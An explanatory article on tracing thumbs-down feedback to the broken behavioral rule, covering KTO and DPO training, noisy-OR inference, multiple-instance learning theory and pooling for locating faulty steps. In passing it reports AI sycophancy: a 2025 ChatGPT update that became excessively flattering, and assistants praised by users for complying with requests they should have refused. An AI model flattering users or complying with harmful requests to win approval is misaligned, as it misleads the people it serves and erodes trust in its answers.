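# Tracing a Single Negative Judgment to the Behavioral Rule That Was Broken

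## What does a single thumbs-down say, and what does it leave out?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. Its developer has trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers also expect the assistant to follow many *rules* at once, where a rule is any stated requirement on its behavior, such as "do not give dosage advice without a caveat". Part of the further training relies on people's judgments of the assistant's replies. Many of these judgments are *holistic labels*, each a single verdict on a whole response, such as a thumbs-down, with no reason attached. *Rule attribution* is the task of working out which rule or rules a negative holistic label was about.

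Suppose someone asks an assistant how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back, reads the reply, and clicks thumbs-down. The developer has set four rules for such replies: attach a caveat to dosage advice, make no false claims, do not talk down to the user, and write no more than the question needs. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations in which one or more of these rules could be broken, and the thumbs-down is consistent with all of them. It is also consistent with an accidental click on a reply that broke no rule. A choice between thumbs-up and thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, but identifying which of the four rules were broken takes up to four.

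### From a click to a change in the model

The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) treats human feedback as a function that takes a prompt and one or more responses and returns a score, a ranking, a written comment or, in the simplest case, a 0 or a 1. According to the survey, simpler formats are easier to collect and to train on but contain less information. How training uses the 0 or 1 depends on the method.

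The older method goes through a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to predict human verdicts and whose output then serves as the score in further training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt x and pick the better one. The reward model r gives each response a number, and the recipe assumes that the gap between the numbers fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

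P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Suppose the ibuprofen reply loses to another that is shorter, kinder and has a caveat. The reward model has to score the losing reply lower, but the formula doesn't determine whether the lower score is due to its length, its tone or the missing caveat.

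Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. A pair is somewhat more informative than a single rating, because whatever the two responses share cannot explain the choice between them. A thumbs-down applies to only one response, so either someone has to supply a better one or the product has to ask the user to compare two, as ChatGPT occasionally does.

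KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, does without the partner. It needs only the label "desirable" or "undesirable" on a single response, which is what a thumb supplies. Let r now stand for the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the frozen copy. For an undesirable response the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

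λ − λ · σ( β(z₀ − r) )

where z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the copy in general, β sets the sensitivity, and λ is the weight given to bad examples. The loss shrinks as r falls below z₀, so training makes the rejected reply less probable. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, and the label therefore bears on the reply from first word to last.

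Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that z₀ forces the model to learn what in particular makes an output good or bad, because a blanket change to the model also moves z₀ and gains nothing. This argument counts against blanket changes but does not help choose among narrower ones. Making long replies rarer and making caveat-free replies rarer could each lower r for the ibuprofen reply and so reduce the loss.

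The same paper shows why the method appeals to companies with a thumbs button. Binary labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also coped with lopsided data. For one good example per ten bad ones, the paper recommends weighting the good ones 10 to 15 times as heavily, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such a mixture still outperformed its DPO counterpart. *SLIME* (2026) still credits KTO with this strength, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to another kind of text generator. However, most of the original evidence came from comparison data in which the researchers labeled each winner good and each loser bad, an assumption they themselves call naive. Annotators who compare two answers on request are also a different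 population from people who click a thumb in passing.

### Which rule, which part, and whether any rule at all

The fifteen combinations cover only *which rule* the reply broke. A thumbs-down also doesn't show *which part* of the response was at fault. A false claim is in one sentence, while condescension may be in a single phrase or throughout the response. Excess length can't be traced to a particular sentence, and a missing caveat can't be found in the text because the model didn't write it.

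Users disagree on what the button refers to. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study feedback tools and tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, participants disagreed on whether the thumbs applied to that item or the whole feature. When a response combined text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs applied only to the listings, some to both the listings and the text, and some to the whole feature.

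The fault may also be missing from the list. The person with the sore back may have wanted the answer in a table, or a stronger drug. They may even have clicked thumbs-down because the reply followed a rule, if the caveat about seeing a doctor annoyed them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) makes the general point about software developers, who can be frustrated by a correct response they do not understand and satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

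Complaints that reflect only one user's preference seem to be common. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected complaints that users had typed in real conversations and used a language model to judge whether each one should apply to everybody who asks the same question. Only 47.9% passed. For example, a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan fails if the user had asked only for a pasta recipe. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 of these decisions, so the figure is a rough but reasonable estimate. These written complaints at least showed what the user privately wanted, which a thumbs-down does not.

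Many products follow a thumbs-down with a menu of reasons, which helps, but Frik and colleagues found gaps in these menus. Some allow only one choice, so a user with two complaints has to leave one out. All the menus they studied had categories for quality, such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only some had categories for harm, bias or offensive content.

### Working backward from one thumbs-down

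How much anyone can infer from the click alone depends on how often the assistant breaks each rule and how strongly users react when it does. A simple way to combine the two is a *noisy-OR* model. Each violation can trigger a thumbs-down independently of the others, and one trigger is enough (hence "OR"), but any violation may fail to trigger one (hence "noisy"). A small extra probability covers stray clicks. All the numbers here are invented, as is the assumption that the four rules break independently of one another.

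| Possible cause | How often it occurs | Chance that it triggers a thumbs-down | Chance that it was present, given a thumbs-down | Chance that it triggered the verdict, given a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dosage caveat | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| False claim | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Condescension | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Excess length | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Stray click | 0.02 | always | 0.08 | 0.08 |

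A reply escapes a thumbs-down only if every possible cause fails to trigger one. The missing caveat triggers one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and so fails to with probability 0.955. The same sum for the other causes gives

P(thumbs-down) = 1 − 0.955 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.24

A reply that is too long avoids a thumbs-down only if its length does not bother the user (0.8) and nothing else triggers a click (0.955 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.98 ≈ 0.83). It therefore draws a thumbs-down with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.83 ≈ 0.34. Since 0.40 of replies are too long and 0.24 of all replies get a thumbs-down, Bayes' rule puts the probability that a reply with a thumbs-down is too long at 0.34 × 0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 0.57.

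Excess length is thus the likeliest fault to find in a rejected reply. It is also a poor explanation of the rejection. Length *triggered* the verdict with probability 0.40 × 0.2 / 0.24, or about 0.33. In the remaining cases where the reply was too long, the length was merely there while something else annoyed the user. The distinction between "the reply broke this rule" and "this violation caused the verdict" matters in practice, because someone who inspects rejected replies and counts their faults measures only the former. (The last column adds up to more than 1 because two causes can trigger the same click.)

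By contrast, a thumbs-down raises the probability of a missing dosage caveat almost fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.19, and when the caveat was missing, its absence was nearly always a cause of the thumbs-down. This is still the least likely of the four faults, though it may well be the most serious for a question about medicine. The most probable full explanation, that the reply was too long but broke no other rule, accounts for only about a quarter of thumbs-downs. In nearly four out of ten, the reply broke two or more rules, and in about 3% it broke none.

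Evidence about one rule also changes the probability that the others were broken. Suppose a pharmacist reads the rejected reply and confirms that the caveat was missing. That omission explains the thumbs-down so well that the probability that the reply was also too long falls from 0.57 to 0.40, its value before the thumbs-down. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

This arithmetic requires the first two columns, which a thumbs-down does not supply. False claims (0.20 × 0.3) and condescension (0.10 × 0.6) each contribute 0.06 to the rate of triggered clicks, so swapping their numbers would not change the overall rate of thumbs-downs. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the same problem in a model of how carefully people click when they compare two answers. Perfectly attentive users who prefer one system 60% of the time produce the same labels as users who would always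 prefer it but, with an attentiveness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly click at random. Distinguishing such cases requires outside knowledge or, under some conditions, many varied verdicts.

### How people really use the button

Real users rarely rate replies, unlike the invented user, who rates every one. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs from an internal coding assistant at Google in the spring of 2025, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers used the thumbs buttons on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. The researchers attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. About 7% of turns contained negative wording, so developers were displeased far more often than the buttons recorded.

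The rarity of clicks doesn't change the probabilities in the table above if the decision to click is unrelated to the kind of fault. But it makes the absence of a thumbs-down much less informative. That absence lowers the probability of excess length from 0.40 to 0.35 if the user always clicks when displeased, but barely changes it if the user clicks only one time in fifty. A developer who counts unrated replies as good is mostly counting replies that users didn't bother to rate.

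But the decision to click probably does depend on the fault. When Frik and colleagues showed eBay users a potentially harmful output, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. Thirteen people are too few to show whether this habit is general, but if it is, thumbs-downs under-represent the most serious violations, and the 0.9 assigned to the missing caveat is too high.

Typed feedback is more common, but how common depends on what counts as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which fewer than 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, often no more specific than "wrong". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user turns, though little of it was praise. They counted a rephrased request as negative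 feedback, which partly explains the gap.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users and describe four barriers that keep people from explaining what went wrong. The assistant loses track of the goal and the user gives up on correcting it, checking an answer takes effort, the problem is hard to put into words, and users give too little detail even when they could give more. Several of the less experienced users had not known they could give feedback at all. When a thumbs-down comes without a reason, we therefore can't conclude that the user had none.

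Because answers are hard to check, a user may believe a false claim and have no reason to give it a thumbs-down, so breaches of the rule against false claims can go unreported. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on distorted advice, often with signs of regret. Thumbs ratings reflect how satisfied the user feels at the time, a weakness that also contributed to a 2025 update making ChatGPT excessively flattering.

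Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what a bare verdict leaves out. They took good answers to hard technical questions and had a language model plant one error in each, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. Then that model and a smaller one revised the damaged answers with varying amounts of help.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Extra errors fixed, larger model | Extra errors fixed, smaller model |
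|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | +3.4 points | +10.3 points |
| What is wrong | +6.3 points | +16.7 points |
| How to fix it | +9.3 points | +31.6 points |

Compared with revising without feedback, the bare verdict helped only about a third as much as full instructions did. The test conditions also favored the verdict, because each answer had a single planted error and the verdict was seldom mistaken. The researchers checked 64 of the damaged answers by hand and found that the planted error had actually spoiled 92.2% of them. The models also only had to revise a single answer, not learn a lasting habit from it.

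Training on real verdicts has worked less well. Liu and colleagues applied KTO to good and bad reactions drawn from chat logs. One 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, improved or held steady on two benchmarks. Another, Vicuna, barely changed on the easier benchmark and got worse on the harder one, falling from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of logs and to 24.3 with the other. Some users in those logs praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused. The method also added noise, because the language model that picked out the feedback caught only 36% of the instances human annotators had marked when they labeled whole conversations.

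Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is more than noise and that the way researchers measure its benefit is at fault. In their tests on real conversations, revisions that used the feedback resolved the complaint more often than revisions that didn't (89% against 70% for the larger model). But when only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, an automated judge preferred it 34% of the time. The argument is strong for the planted errors, where human checkers largely agreed with the automated test of whether a revision had worked, but weaker for the real conversations, where agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It also concerns complaints in words, and a thumbs-down shows only displeasure. In the ibuprofen case, a complaint in words would have singled out one of the sixteen explanations.

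## When can many thumbs-downs together reveal the broken rule?

One thumbs-down on the ibuprofen reply leaves sixteen possible explanations. Verdicts on a thousand different replies provide much more information, because the replies don't all have the same faults. If users keep rejecting replies that lack a dosage caveat, whatever else is in them, and keep accepting long ones, the missing caveat is the likely cause. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since the 1990s as *multiple-instance learning* (MIL), which means learning to label single items when only groups of items have labels. They call each group a *bag* and each item in it an *instance*.

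### From molecules to replies

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Each person in an office has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith has to work out what shape a key needs to open that door, but the staff hand over whole chains without pointing out the right key, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the lock.

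The practical problem was drug design. A drug molecule typically works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule, and it can take many shapes by rotating its bonds. Chemists can measure whether the molecule binds but not which of its shapes did the binding. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances:

f(m) = 1 if g(x) = 1 for at least one shape x of molecule m, and 0 otherwise

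Here f is the observed result for the molecule and g is the unobserved result for a single shape. This is the *standard MIL assumption* that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. An inactive molecule therefore shows that none of its shapes binds, while an active one shows only that at least one does.

Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms on predicting which molecules smell musky to people, using two sets of about a hundred molecules each. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity and treated every shape of a musky molecule as musky did very poorly. The best algorithm looked for a range of values for each shape measurement, so that every musky molecule had at least one shape within all the ranges and no other molecule had any. Of its predictions, 89% were correct. The unsuccessful approach resembles training on a bare thumbs-down, which lowers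 the probability of the whole rejected reply, including its sound sentences.

With feedback, a rejected reply is a *positive* bag, because "positive" here means that a fault is present. The instances can be either of two things.

We can treat a reply as a set of parts, such as sentences, and assume that the user rejects it if at least one sentence is faulty. This works well for false claims but badly for a missing caveat or excess length, because those faults aren't in any one sentence.

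The items in the bag can also be the rules themselves. The reply is then a bag of four checks, for the caveat, false claims, condescension and length, and the user rejects it if at least one check fails. All four faults fit this scheme, but it is harder to learn from. When the items are sentences, the same test applies to each one, such as whether it is false, so all the verdicts are evidence about that test. But each rule has its own test, so the learning program has to learn four tests from one stream of verdicts, and knowing what users find condescending doesn't help it work out what they find too long.

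Sabato and Tishby, in *Homogeneous Multi-Instance Learning with Arbitrary Dependence*, compared the number of labels that the two arrangements require. They used the VC-dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of tests can label in every possible way. The number of labels needed for reliable learning grows in proportion to it. Suppose that the family of tests for single instances has VC-dimension d and that a bag holds r instances. With a separate test for each position in the bag, the VC-dimension for bags is at least r(d − 2). With one shared test, it grows only with the logarithm of r, and Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, put it at no more than 2d·log₂(2er), or 16 if that is larger. For d = 10 and r = 100, separate tests give at least 800 and a shared test at most 182. (The figure for separate tests assumes that the contents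 of each position can vary freely, which is only roughly true of the tone, length and accuracy of a reply.)

The task is much easier if the developer already has a working test for each rule, such as a word count for length, because the only unknown is then which faults users object to. The bag becomes the list of features found in a reply, and the developer asks whether each one draws a thumbs-down.

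### Finding the rule by elimination

A hypothetical rater judges every reply, never misclicks, and rejects a reply exactly when it has a fault the rater minds. The rater may mind any combination of the four faults, including none, so there are 16 possible rule sets at the start. The rater's verdicts on five replies to the ibuprofen question narrow them down.

| Reply | Faults | Verdict | Rule sets still possible |
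|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 400 mg, obviously. Everybody knows that." | Missing caveat, condescension | Down | 12 |
| "Back pain affects people of all ages and has many causes. Take 400 mg." | Missing caveat, excess length | Down | 10 |
| "Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer. Even you can manage that." | Condescension | Up | 4 |
| "Back pain affects people of all ages and has many causes. Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer." | Excess length | Up | 2 |
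| "Take 400 mg. It cannot upset your stomach." | Missing caveat, false claim | Down | 2 |

The two rejections at the top leave ten rule sets, and the two approvals that follow reduce these to two. An approval rules out every feature of the reply as a cause of rejection, because the rater would have rejected the reply if any of them were objectionable. Once condescension is ruled out, only the missing caveat can explain the first rejection. An approved reply that shares a suspected feature with rejected ones is a *contrast example*.

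The rating of the fifth reply adds no information, because the rater certainly minds a missing caveat and would be expected to give a thumbs-down whether or not they also mind false claims. A reply with a proper caveat and a false claim, such as a promise that the pill works within seconds, would settle the matter. A thumbs-down would show that the rater minds false claims, since nothing else in the reply could be to blame, and a thumbs-up would show that they don't.

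But suppose this assistant makes false claims only in replies that also lack a caveat. The two remaining rule sets then give the same verdict on every reply it will ever write, so no analysis could tell which is the true one, even with a million more verdicts. Statisticians say that the rule is not *identifiable* from such data.

Ratings can't show which of two features the rater minds if the features always occur together. If every condescending reply is too long and every reply that is too long is condescending, then "the rater minds condescension", "the rater minds length" and "the rater minds both" predict the same rating for every reply. Sabato and Tishby give an extreme case in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so every bag is labeled positive and the labels contain no information about which instances are positive.

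A different kind of data can help where more of the same kind can't. A developer who controls the replies can write one for each candidate feature, with that feature present and all the others absent. If the labels are noiseless, 4 such replies are enough to distinguish all 16 possibilities, and 23 would settle the status of 23 candidate rules. But some features are hard to isolate. For example, it is easy to write a short reply that is condescending, but hard to write a short one that explains something in detail.

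### Predicting the verdict without knowing the rule

Ordinary logs contain only the replies the assistant happened to write, but they can be enough to predict users' verdicts. A standard result in learning theory shows how many labels that takes.

Take 23 candidate rules, each with a known test, and assume again that the labels are noiseless. The rater may enforce any subset of the 23, so there are 2²³ rule sets, about 8.4 million. Call a rule set *bad* if it predicts the wrong verdict on more than 5% of replies. A bad rule set matches the verdict on one randomly drawn reply with probability below 0.95, and on m independently drawn replies with probability below 0.95ᵐ, which is at most e^(−0.05m). The probability that *any* bad rule set matches all m verdicts is therefore at most 2²³ · e^(−0.05m). Requiring this to be no more than 5% and solving for m gives a case of the general bound that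 Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, state in their lecture notes:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) = 20 × (15.94 + 3.00) ≈ 378.8

where |H| is the number of rule sets, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. With 379 labeled replies, any rule set that fits all the verdicts will, with 95% confidence, predict at least 95% of future ones. Each further candidate rule raises the requirement by only about 14 labels.

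The term ln |H| is there because some bad rule sets will fit a small sample by luck if there are enough of them. Schapire demonstrated this in class by asking students to guess a hidden string of zeros and ones generated by coin flips. The student who did best on the first ten positions got 20% of them wrong, but 40% of the next ten.

The bound applies to any rule set that fits the labels, and many may fit. Elimination chooses the largest one. It starts by treating all 23 candidates as forbidden, then removes every feature that appears in an approved reply. With noiseless labels, it never removes a real rule but may keep harmless features. Suppose a harmless feature appears in an approved reply only once per thousand replies. The chance that 379 replies include no such case is 0.999³⁷⁹, or about 68%, so elimination will probably still treat the feature as forbidden. That mistake makes only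 0.1% of predictions wrong, well within the 5% allowance. If 22 of the 23 candidates were harmless features of this kind, removing all of them with 95% confidence would take about 6,100 labels, by a similar calculation. If one of them never appeared in an approved reply, no number of labels would be enough to remove it.

A developer who only wants to forecast the current assistant's thumbs-down rate can ignore the difference. It matters when someone uses the learned rule set to change the assistant, because the changed assistant writes different replies, in which features that used to occur together may no longer do so. The 95% guarantee covers only replies drawn from the same source as the training data.

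### What independence buys

When the instances are sentences, the faulty one can be easier to find. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that if the instances in all bags are drawn independently from one distribution, learning from bags is in principle no harder than learning from single instances with a certain kind of labeling error.

The method takes one sentence at random from each reply and gives it the reply's label. A false sentence always gets the correct label, because users reject every reply that contains one. A true sentence gets the wrong label only if another sentence in the reply is false. The errors are therefore *one-sided*, affecting only true sentences. Because sentences are false independently of one another, the error rate is the same for every true sentence. If replies have eight sentences and each is false with probability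 0.05, a true sentence comes from a rejected reply with probability 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, while a false one always does. Given enough examples, a program can detect that gap. In replies of 40 sentences, the 30% rises to 86%, and the smaller gap takes more data to detect.

Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) point out in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces* that every family of tests known to be efficiently learnable from single labeled instances is also known to be learnable with one-sided errors, and therefore from bags of independent instances.

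However, the sentences of a reply are far from independent. An assistant that misremembers the maximum dose may repeat the error in the next sentence and then base advice on it. A harmless opening such as "The short answer is simple" may appear mostly in careless replies. Its error rate is then much higher than that of other true sentences, and if it appears only in rejected replies, it cannot be distinguished from a false claim by the labels alone. Sabato and Tishby consider even approximate independence implausible for most uses of MIL, because a bag usually describes a complex object with related parts.

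They therefore studied what can still be learned when the instances may depend on each other in any way. The number of labels needed still grows slowly as replies get longer. Under their bound of 2d·log₂(2er), going from 10 sentences per reply to 100 raises the VC-dimension limit by less than 60%. For the related problem of separating bags by a wide margin, their bounds grow with a power of the logarithm of the bag size. These results also hold if the user's verdict is some other function of the sentence labels, such as a thumbs-down only when a reply has at least two faults, provided the learning program is given that function.

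Their simple algorithm copies each bag's label onto all its instances, gives each instance from a positive bag 1/r of the weight of an instance from a negative bag, and passes the result to an ordinary learning program. With ten-sentence replies, a sentence from an accepted reply counts ten times as much as one from a rejected reply. This makes sense because only one of the ten sentences may have caused the rejection. The learning program must be able to handle one-sided error, and the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the bag.

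The guarantee covers verdicts on whole bags. Sabato and Tishby don't try to label single instances, which they say is impossible in general, for the reason their extreme case shows. Dropping the independence assumption also removed their means of finding the faulty sentence.

### When the computation itself is hard

Even where the data determine the answer, finding it may take too long. The best-known hardness result for MIL, by Auer, Long and Srinivasan (1998), applies only to a specific setting. As Sabato and Tishby describe it, each position in the bag has its own test, each test is a box (a range of allowed values on each measurement), and the bags may come from any distribution. An algorithm that learned such tests in time polynomial in both the number of positions and the number of measurements could also learn arbitrary logical formulas written as an OR of ANDs. If the algorithm must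 express its answer as boxes, this is possible only if RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. If it may answer in any form, it would solve a learning problem that was still open when Sabato and Tishby wrote.

This is the case where the rules are the instances and their tests are unknown. But the result describes how the difficulty grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for four rules. It also doesn't apply to 23 rules with known tests, where elimination takes one pass through the data.

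A shared test can also be hard to find. Diochnos and colleagues studied halfspaces, tests that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any halfspace fits a collection of labeled bags is NP-complete for every fixed bag size of three or more. Their proof treats a rejection as a logical clause, such as "this sentence or that one or the third is faulty". A large set of such clauses can encode a logic puzzle that no known method solves quickly in all cases. Elimination avoids this difficulty because it can treat every feature not yet cleared as a fault. A halfspace may not be able to do this, because weights that mark one sentence as faulty may have to mark another as acceptable.

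Blum and Kalai's method still learns halfspaces efficiently when the instances are independent. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, which covers arbitrary collections of bags, while independent draws produce only some of the possible distributions over bags.

### How much contrast is enough

Single instances can be identified under a weaker condition than independence. Doran and Ray gave an early version of this condition in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*. In their model, accurate instance labels are learnable if every negative instance has a nonzero probability of appearing in some negative bag. For feedback, this means that every harmless feature has to appear in an acceptable reply at least occasionally.

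Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make the condition quantitative. They call it the *M-assumption*. Let S be any set of harmless instances. Write C⁺(S) for the rejected bags that contain at least one member of S, and C⁻(S) for the acceptable bags that do. There must be a single constant M such that, for every S that ever appears,

P(C⁺(S)) / P(C⁻(S)) ≤ M

A harmless instance may appear more often in rejected responses than in acceptable ones, but only up to a limit, so at least a fraction 1/(1 + M) of the responses containing it must be acceptable. If M is 19, that is at least one response in twenty.

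Under this condition and the standard MIL assumption, Jia and colleagues prove that a suitable training objective has one best solution, which labels every instance correctly except possibly those that have no chance of appearing. The objective combines the instances' scores, giving the most weight to the most suspicious ones. The proof limits the size of a bag but doesn't require its contents to be independent. Independence would guarantee the M-assumption. In the example with eight independent sentences, about 70% of the replies that contain a given true sentence are acceptable. The theorem describes the best solution with unlimited data, and Jia and colleagues note that it doesn't show that training will reach that solution.

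They call the assumption mild because M can be any finite number, but it may not be mild for an assistant with fixed habits. Suppose the assistant apologizes only after it has misunderstood the question. Apologies are harmless, but they never appear in an acceptable reply, so P(C⁻(S)) is zero and no M is large enough. The false claims in the elimination example would raise the same problem if the rater didn't mind them, because they would then be a harmless feature that appears only in rejected replies.

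### Reading silence as approval

All these methods need acceptable replies for contrast, but users seldom mark a reply as acceptable. Counting every unrated reply as approved would supply more than enough, though some of those replies may not be acceptable.

Elimination fails when silence is read as approval. If displeased users click one time in fifty, a real fault has a 98% chance of being ruled out the first time it appears, and elimination never restores a feature it has ruled out. Soon no candidates remain, although thumbs-downs keep arriving. Reading silence as approval makes the M-assumption easy to satisfy, because harmless features then appear in many "approved" replies. But faults appear in them too, so the standard MIL assumption no longer holds.

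The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* identifies the same weakness in a version of elimination for logical formulas, which makes drastic and irreversible changes based on one example. It describes relying on frequencies over many examples instead. Applied to feedback, this means comparing how often replies with and without a given feature draw a thumbs-down. Suppose that other faults displease users in 20% of replies and that displeased users still click one time in fifty. A thousand replies with a harmless feature would then draw about 4 thumbs-downs, and a thousand with a fault that always displeases users would draw about 20. A few thousand replies are enough to tell the two apart, whereas the perfect rater needed only one well-chosen reply.

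The chapter's guarantees apply when every label has the same probability, below one half, of being wrong. A missing click can turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse, and how often it does so depends on the fault, since users may not notice a false claim. If false claims themselves prompted a thumbs-down in only one of every thousand replies containing them, those replies would get about 5 thumbs-downs per thousand, hardly more than the 4 for replies with a harmless feature. If nobody noticed the false claims, the two rates would be equal, and false claims would count as harmless however many replies the developer collected.

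Some methods tolerate a moderate amount of this error. When Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in their mathematical training data with faulty ones still labeled correct, their model's score for locating errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. At the invented rates used earlier for the ibuprofen replies, with one thumbs-down per fifty displeased users, more than a fifth of the replies without a thumbs-down would have displeased someone. That is a similar amount of error, but Jia and colleagues' experiment included nothing like a fault that users systematically overlook.

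Leaving unrated replies out of the data avoids these false clearances, though a user can also give a thumbs-up to a reply without noticing its false claim. Excluding unrated replies also leaves very little data. For 23 candidate rules, the bound is 379 labels even when all are correct, nearly twice as many as the Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study supplied in nine weeks.

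## Can a trained model locate the fault from whole-response labels?

Elimination works only if the developer has a list of candidate features and a test for each. Nobody can list every form of condescension, and there is no simple test for a false claim. A neural network can learn such tests from examples. It scores how likely each part of a reply is to be faulty, then combines the scores into one predicted verdict. Training compares this prediction with the user's verdict and adjusts how the network scores the parts. If the scores for the parts are accurate, they show where the fault is, even though nobody marked it.

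### Pooling the part scores

Combining the scores into a verdict is called *pooling*, and the choice of formula decides which parts take the blame for a rejection. Suppose a user rejects this reply to the ibuprofen question, and a partly trained network has scored its four sentences as follows:

1. "Ibuprofen can ease a sore back." (0.1)
2. "It works within seconds." (0.6)
3. "Take 200 to 400 mg with food." (0.2)
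4. "Do not take it if you have had an ulcer." (0.1)

Write pᵢ for the score of part i, n for the number of parts and V for the predicted probability of rejection. Three common formulas are

mean: V = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

max: V = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

softmax-weighted sum: V = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The *temperature* α in the last formula sets how evenly the weights spread. A value near zero gives almost all the weight to the highest score, as max pooling does, and a very large value gives every part the same weight, as the mean does.

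Because the user rejected the reply, training raises V by raising each part's score in proportion to that part's influence on V. This proportion is the part's share of the blame.

| Pooling | V | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Max | 0.60 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 6% | 77% | 10% | 6% |
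| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 1 | 0.30 | 21% | 35% | 23% | 21% |

Mean pooling conflicts with the standard MIL assumption that one fault is enough for a rejection. If one sentence in a ten-sentence reply scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the mean is only 0.1, and training can raise it only by raising the scores of harmless sentences. Max pooling matches the assumption but attributes the rejection entirely to the sentence the network currently scores highest. If that had been the dosage sentence, training would have needed accepted replies with similar dosage sentences to correct the mistake.

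*Attention pooling* works differently. The network represents each part as a list of numbers zᵢ, and a separate function ω decides how much each part counts:

V = ψ( Σ aᵢzᵢ ), where aᵢ = exp(ω(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ω(zⱼ))

Here ψ turns the blended list into a verdict. The part scores in the example don't determine the weights aᵢ, so the table has no row for attention. A sentence with a large weight influenced the verdict, but it may have done so in the reply's favor. The warning about ulcers could get the largest weight because it makes the reply more acceptable.

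### Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical argument

Jia and colleagues proved that, under their M-assumption, an ideally trained model can label every instance correctly. They also tested the idea on math solutions that a language model writes in steps. Their model has to learn to find the first wrong step from many solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer is correct.

They assume that a solution is correct exactly when every step is correct, which is the standard MIL assumption applied to steps. This assumption occasionally fails. In one of their examples, the problem is to find distinct whole numbers that multiply to 84 and have the smallest possible sum. The solution's third step chooses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which repeats a number, and gets a sum of 14. The trained model gave the four steps scores of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94, correctly placing the first error at step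 3. But 14 is the right answer, because 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14, so a label based on the final answer would have marked this solution correct.

Each score applies to an opening of the solution, so the bag contains step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. An opening that contains an error is faulty, and so is every longer one. The score should therefore jump at the first wrong step.

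Max pooling failed on this task. The longest opening is the whole solution, so a network that scores it correctly and gives every shorter opening a zero can predict every verdict without locating any errors. When Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its scores on 1,024 wrong solutions stayed near zero until each solution's last step and then rose sharply. The model's ability to locate errors improved early in training and then collapsed.

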